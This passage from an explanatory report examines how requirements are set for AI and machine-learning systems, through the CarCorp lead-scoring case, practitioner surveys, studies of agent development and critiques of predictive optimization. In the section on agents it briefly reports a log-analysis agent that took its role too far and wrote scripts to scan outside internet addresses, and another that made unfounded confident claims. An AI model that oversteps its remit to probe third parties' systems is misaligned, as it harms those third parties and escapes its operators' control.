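| can get a loan | Dealers have different rules, so one may finance a person whom another refuses |
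| can get a loan from a particular dealer | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| has a high credit score | CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of leads, as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next |
| has a credit score above 500 | Many leads were in the range 476–525, and the model did little better there than a coin flip |

The threshold of 500 came from market research and, to some extent, word of mouth. It was convenient because the team now had to reconcile only the overlapping ranges around 500. The data scientist added free tax statistics for each postcode, but they didn't help. A credit agency sold richer data, but he couldn't tell without buying it whether it would help. Two months later the company halted the project.

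If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 rule, nobody below 500 would have reached one, even if a dealer had financed similar people before. On the other hand, matching would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas don't think it's obvious which version is fairer.

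The staff never explicitly debated this. They saw each change as a way around a shortage of data, and the cost and availability of data influenced the project far more than anyone's ethical views did. Teams also make many of these decisions quickly, before anyone knows whether the project will work, and rarely return to them. When the business analyst explained why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it was to separate people around a score of 500, which had not been the original aim.

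No version of the goal covered what happened to borrowers after they got the loan. Someone who could never repay would have counted as a good lead as long as a dealer approved them. The only borrower protection that affected the project was a federal law that barred CarCorp from getting exact credit scores without people's consent. The law limited the data the team could use but did not change what the team was trying to predict.

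This was one project in one company. The researchers chose it because the changes in its goal were especially easy to see, but they observed similar dynamics in several other projects.

### What practitioners report

In *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who build systems with machine-learning components. They received 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. Respondents rated understanding the problem and setting requirements as the most important and most complex stage of a project.

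Requirements specialists seldom do this work. Of those who answered, 56% said project leaders handle requirements, 55% said data scientists do, and 11% said requirements engineers do. Teams most often recorded requirements in notebooks (37%), which are files where data scientists write and run code. Almost 17% said their teams did not document requirements at all. Without written requirements, a team has nothing to check with Zave and Jackson's rule, and a newcomer can't find out which assumptions the model depends on.

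Two thirds of respondents named managing customers' expectations among the hardest tasks, and 57% named aligning requirements with the data, which was CarCorp's problem. Only 34% named the choice of metrics. The developer of the American care-management software may also have found that choice easy, even though it caused most of the bias. Practitioners are likely to notice problems that delay a project, but a bad proxy may not delay it.

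Alves and colleagues print confidence intervals less than one percentage point wide, which makes the figures look more exact than they are. With 170 people chosen at random, a result of 56% would have a margin of error of about seven points. The researchers recruited their participants through partner companies and social media, mostly in Europe and South America, rather than at random.

Data scientists and engineers in the United States described related problems to the research organisation RAND for its 2024 report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*. They came from industry and universities, and there were 65 of them, according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* One of the five main causes of failure they gave was that people misunderstood the problem or explained it badly. For example, managers ask for an algorithm to set a price.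 They want the price with the highest profit margin, but data scientists who don't know the business build a model that sells as many items as possible. Suppose a shop buys mugs for £6 and can sell 150 at £8 or 100 at £10. The model would set the price at £8, for a profit of £300, although £10 would earn £400.

One interviewee's teams were ordered to use AI on data whose patterns a few if-then rules could have captured. RAND recommends making sure technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting, and keeping each team on one problem for at least a year. Most interviewees built models, so they may have noticed their managers' mistakes more readily than their own.

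### Requirements that appear after the agent is built

Teams that build AI agents seem to rely even less on a specification written in advance. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. From the interviews they derived a cycle in which a team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds a version, watches how the agent behaves and revises the requirements. The system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, often serves as the requirements document. One developer mentioned a requirement that is "always both stated and unstated, that the model must work well".

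Because the same request can produce different outputs, the teams can't specify an exact result. They describe acceptable behaviour and test for it repeatedly. Failures then reveal missing requirements. One agent, built to analyse computer logs, took its role as an "analyst" so literally that it began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses, and a developer proposed rewriting its prompt completely. In another project, the team found that its agent made confident claims without grounds. The team added a requirement against this, and the product manager delayed the release.

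This way of working suits agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their instructions, but a team learns only from the failures it sees. One practitioner's team often had a language model write the test cases, and another worked out the difficult cases with the client. The client usually decides whether the agent is good enough. If an agent harms someone other than its client or user, such as the owner of one of those internet addresses, the team may never find out.

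Not every project follows this cycle. In one small project with a clear scope, the first written requirements were nearly right. Six of the participants later reviewed the researchers' account and recognised their own work in it. Their agreement is evidence that the account is accurate, but not that the practice it describes is good.

### The limits of asking the builders

People who answer a survey can report only the problems they know about, so a question about difficulties will not reveal an unstated constraint, which is one that nobody on the team thought of. CarCorp's analyst could describe the trouble with credit scores at length, but a questionnaire would probably not have led him to mention borrowers who can't repay.

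The studies also draw on people who make systems or advise on them. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), which examines how to turn duties under the AI Act into requirements, began with ten participants, five from industry and five from universities, most of them in Germany. Such people can explain how a legal duty reaches a programmer, but a benefit claimant or a patient might have told the researchers whether the duty made any difference.

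Figures on failed projects are also limited because surveys define failure differently. A 2025 MIT study found that 95% of AI pilot projects had failed, meaning that they produced no discernible savings or rise in profits, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). The researchers interviewed 150 executives, surveyed 350 employees and looked at 300 projects. Other surveys count as failures pilots that never reached production or that companies abandoned.

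None of these definitions measures harm, and some can be misleading about it. The care-management software was a commercial success despite its bias. Amsterdam's Smart Check would count as a failure because the city dropped it, although dropping it spared people needless investigations. If companies got better at putting pilots into use, the failure rate would fall, but more people could be harmed.

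### Does early work on requirements reduce harm?

A direct test would compare the harm caused in use by similar systems, some built by teams that worked carefully on requirements at the start and some by teams that didn't. None of the studies described here does this.

The evidence on participation comes mainly from projects that used it. In *REConnect*, Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 community projects by student teams at the University of Victoria between 2022 and 2025, including a system for coordinating blood donations in rural Nepal and a tool that helps homeless women in Canada find shelters. They concluded that requirements work succeeds when developers build trust, design with the community and enable people to change things themselves. Representatives of four community partners agreed. But the researchers developed these principles from their own programme and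 had no comparison group of similar projects that did not follow them.

Damian and colleagues cite earlier research which found that active user participation helped software to be adopted, made it easier to use and contributed to successful projects. However, a harmful system does more damage if people adopt it. The researchers also cite a warning that participation, as designers usually practise it, neglects the history and circumstances of marginalised communities. For example, a workshop on a weekday afternoon leaves out people who can't take time off work.

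Trials of value-based engineering, a method for eliciting values, counted the possible harms people listed at the planning stage, not the harms that occurred. Guides to framing a problem have also hardly been tested against actual outcomes, and practitioners may not use them. Alves and colleagues found little use of the ML Canvas, a template for describing a machine-learning project. The best-known process guide, CRISP-DM, was published in 2000 and starts with "business understanding". Analysts who follow it must convert a business goal into a data-mining problem, the step where CarCorp's team got stuck, but Passi and Barocas complain that the guide barely explains how.

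This is partly because the research field is young. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work published between 2010 and mid-2021 and found only 43 relevant studies among 2,787 initial search results and the papers linked to them. Thirty included some empirical investigation, and the other 13 only proposed an idea or a model. Most of the empirical work was about self-driving vehicles and requirements for data, with much less on ethics, trust and explainability.

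A direct test would also be expensive. Suppose one system in ten causes serious harm and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 430 projects in each group. They would have to follow the projects for years and assign the method at random, because teams that volunteer for it are probably more careful anyway. A cheaper experiment would give many teams the same brief with a hidden fault, such as a label that underestimates one group's needs, and count how many find it before building anything. This would show whether a method helps people notice omissions, but not whether they act on them.

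For now, the case for early work depends on individual examples and on how little effort the checks take. The developer of the care-management software could have used existing data to compare spending with illness across racial groups. When the researchers and the manufacturer later changed the target, most of the measured bias disappeared. This example shows that a choice made at the requirements stage can cause a large harm, and that a better choice was available. It doesn't show how often a workshop or a checklist would have led anyone to make that better choice.

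### No definitive formulation

Some critics doubt the idea of starting from a well-stated need. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that social problems have no definitive formulation. They called these problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones such as solving an equation, where everyone can agree what the task is and when it is finished.

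Rittel and Webber argued that nobody can describe a wicked problem fully without already having solutions in mind. If poverty means low income, for example, one can ask whether the cause is a weak economy or a lack of skills. If it is a lack of skills, then schools are part of the problem, and perhaps pupils' health and home life are too. Each explanation points to a different remedy, and the analysis has no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Rittel and Webber added that every attempt counts, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then restore everything.

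CarCorp's staff worked out what they meant by a good lead by trying to predict it, and the teams in the study of AI agents found requirements by watching failures. A rule that teams must finish their requirements before building anything would therefore fail for many social problems.

A team can still write useful requirements by treating its formulation of the problem as provisional and committing to it in stages. It might first test a model on old records, then on a few hundred live cases with a person checking each result, and expand its use only if the results meet conditions the team published beforehand. At each stage, somebody would have to ask whether the problem still looks the same, as well as whether the model is accurate. Amsterdam did most of this, but it did not use its tests to reconsider whether to score applicants at all.

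The point about motorways limits this reply. An operator can withdraw software in an afternoon, but a patient who missed a place in a care programme last year has still lost a year of care. The size of each stage should therefore depend on how much of the harm could be undone. Revision after launch also needs people with the time and authority to do it. San Francisco's officials could explore new school timetables in a spreadsheet, whereas patient groups in Britain waited years for agreed changes to the liver scheme.

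### When prediction is the wrong form

Another objection is to a common way of meeting a need, even when the need is clear. In 2023, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Against Predictive Optimization* that organisations should be much slower to base decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of what those people will do or what will happen to them.

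They list seven recurring flaws, several of which have appeared in this report's cases: the recorded outcome differs from the one people care about, the people in the training data differ from those the system is later used on, and adjusting the algorithm can't remove unfairness between groups. They also argue that many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method, that people change their behaviour to suit the system, and that giving people a proper right to contest decisions takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

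The remaining flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In an invented example, a city can give grants to 100 tenants to prevent evictions.

| Tenants | Evicted without a grant | Evicted with a grant | Evictions prevented by 100 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 10% | 40 |

If the city used a perfectly accurate model of risk to assign grants, it would give every grant to the first group, whose debts are too large for a grant to clear. The city would prevent 5 evictions when it could have prevented 40. More data about who gets evicted wouldn't correct this, because the city needs to know what difference a grant makes. It could find out by giving some of the grants at random.

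Defenders of prediction can answer that scarce places have to go to somebody. Without a model, a hospital would rely on doctors, a queue, a lottery or a written rule. These methods have faults too. Caseworkers in Amsterdam were biased, and doctors did little to correct the scores in the care programme. If the aim of allocating donor livers is to gain years of life, it is also hard to avoid estimating survival with and without a transplant.

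This answer works only if someone makes the comparison. A team considering prediction should have to show that prediction does better than a simple rule or a lottery, judged by the outcome people care about rather than by accuracy. The natural time to do this is early in requirements work, because a need stated without reference to technology leaves the other options open. The objection also applies only to systems that forecast an individual's future to decide what that person deserves. Boston's timetable and the contact-tracing apps raised hard conflicts of values, but neither did this.

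### Choices that engineers should not settle

Public goals are often vague because vague wording can win support from people who disagree. Council members may all vote for "fair and effective checks" because each understands the words differently. An engineer who turns the phrase into a formula picks one of those meanings, which settles a political disagreement without a vote.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone can't remove this vagueness. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system or its designers have yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard, so there is none to learn. Amsterdam could learn from data how many applications contained mistakes, but not whether preventing some people's debts justified treating every applicant as a possible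 suspect.

Dobbe and colleagues explain why such choices are hard using the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better, nor are they equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would decide the matter. But if Amsterdam had expected Smart Check to keep 126 people a year out of debt collection instead of 125, hardly anyone on either side would have changed their mind. Chang wrote about one person choosing. Dobbe and colleagues point out that with several parties the choice becomes political, because the parties have different interests and unequal power.

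Dobbe and colleagues say developers should look for such choices, bring them to the people affected and make a commitment, a pledge about how the system is intended to operate. They don't conclude that engineers should stop until politicians have defined every term. Developers also need a way to receive dissent, which the paper defines as feedback that is unlike anything they have heard before and challenges the basis of the agreement. The Participation Council's request to stop Smart Check was dissent, while its advice to remove a variable was ordinary feedback. A consultation form with boxes for comments on accuracy and privacy would have had room for the advice but not for the request to stop.

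For a public system, the practical approach is for engineers to calculate what each option would do and to whom, and for an elected or otherwise accountable body to choose among the options in public and record its reasons. The choice has to be concrete enough for people to understand how it would affect them. Boston's vote did not meet this condition because it covered only the criteria.

A public decision can still be unfair, since a majority may choose the option that puts the burden on a few. It is also slow, and councillors may prefer to keep a goal vague because a precise one would divide them. But the program can't run without a number. If the council doesn't choose one, a developer will, or it will come from whatever data are available.

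Private companies have no such body. Nobody outside CarCorp could have voted on whether people with credit scores below 500 should reach a dealer, and the applicants would probably never have known about the rule. The public can usually decide trade-offs for a company like that only through law. The federal credit law constrained CarCorp, but it left the company free to decide what counted as a good lead.
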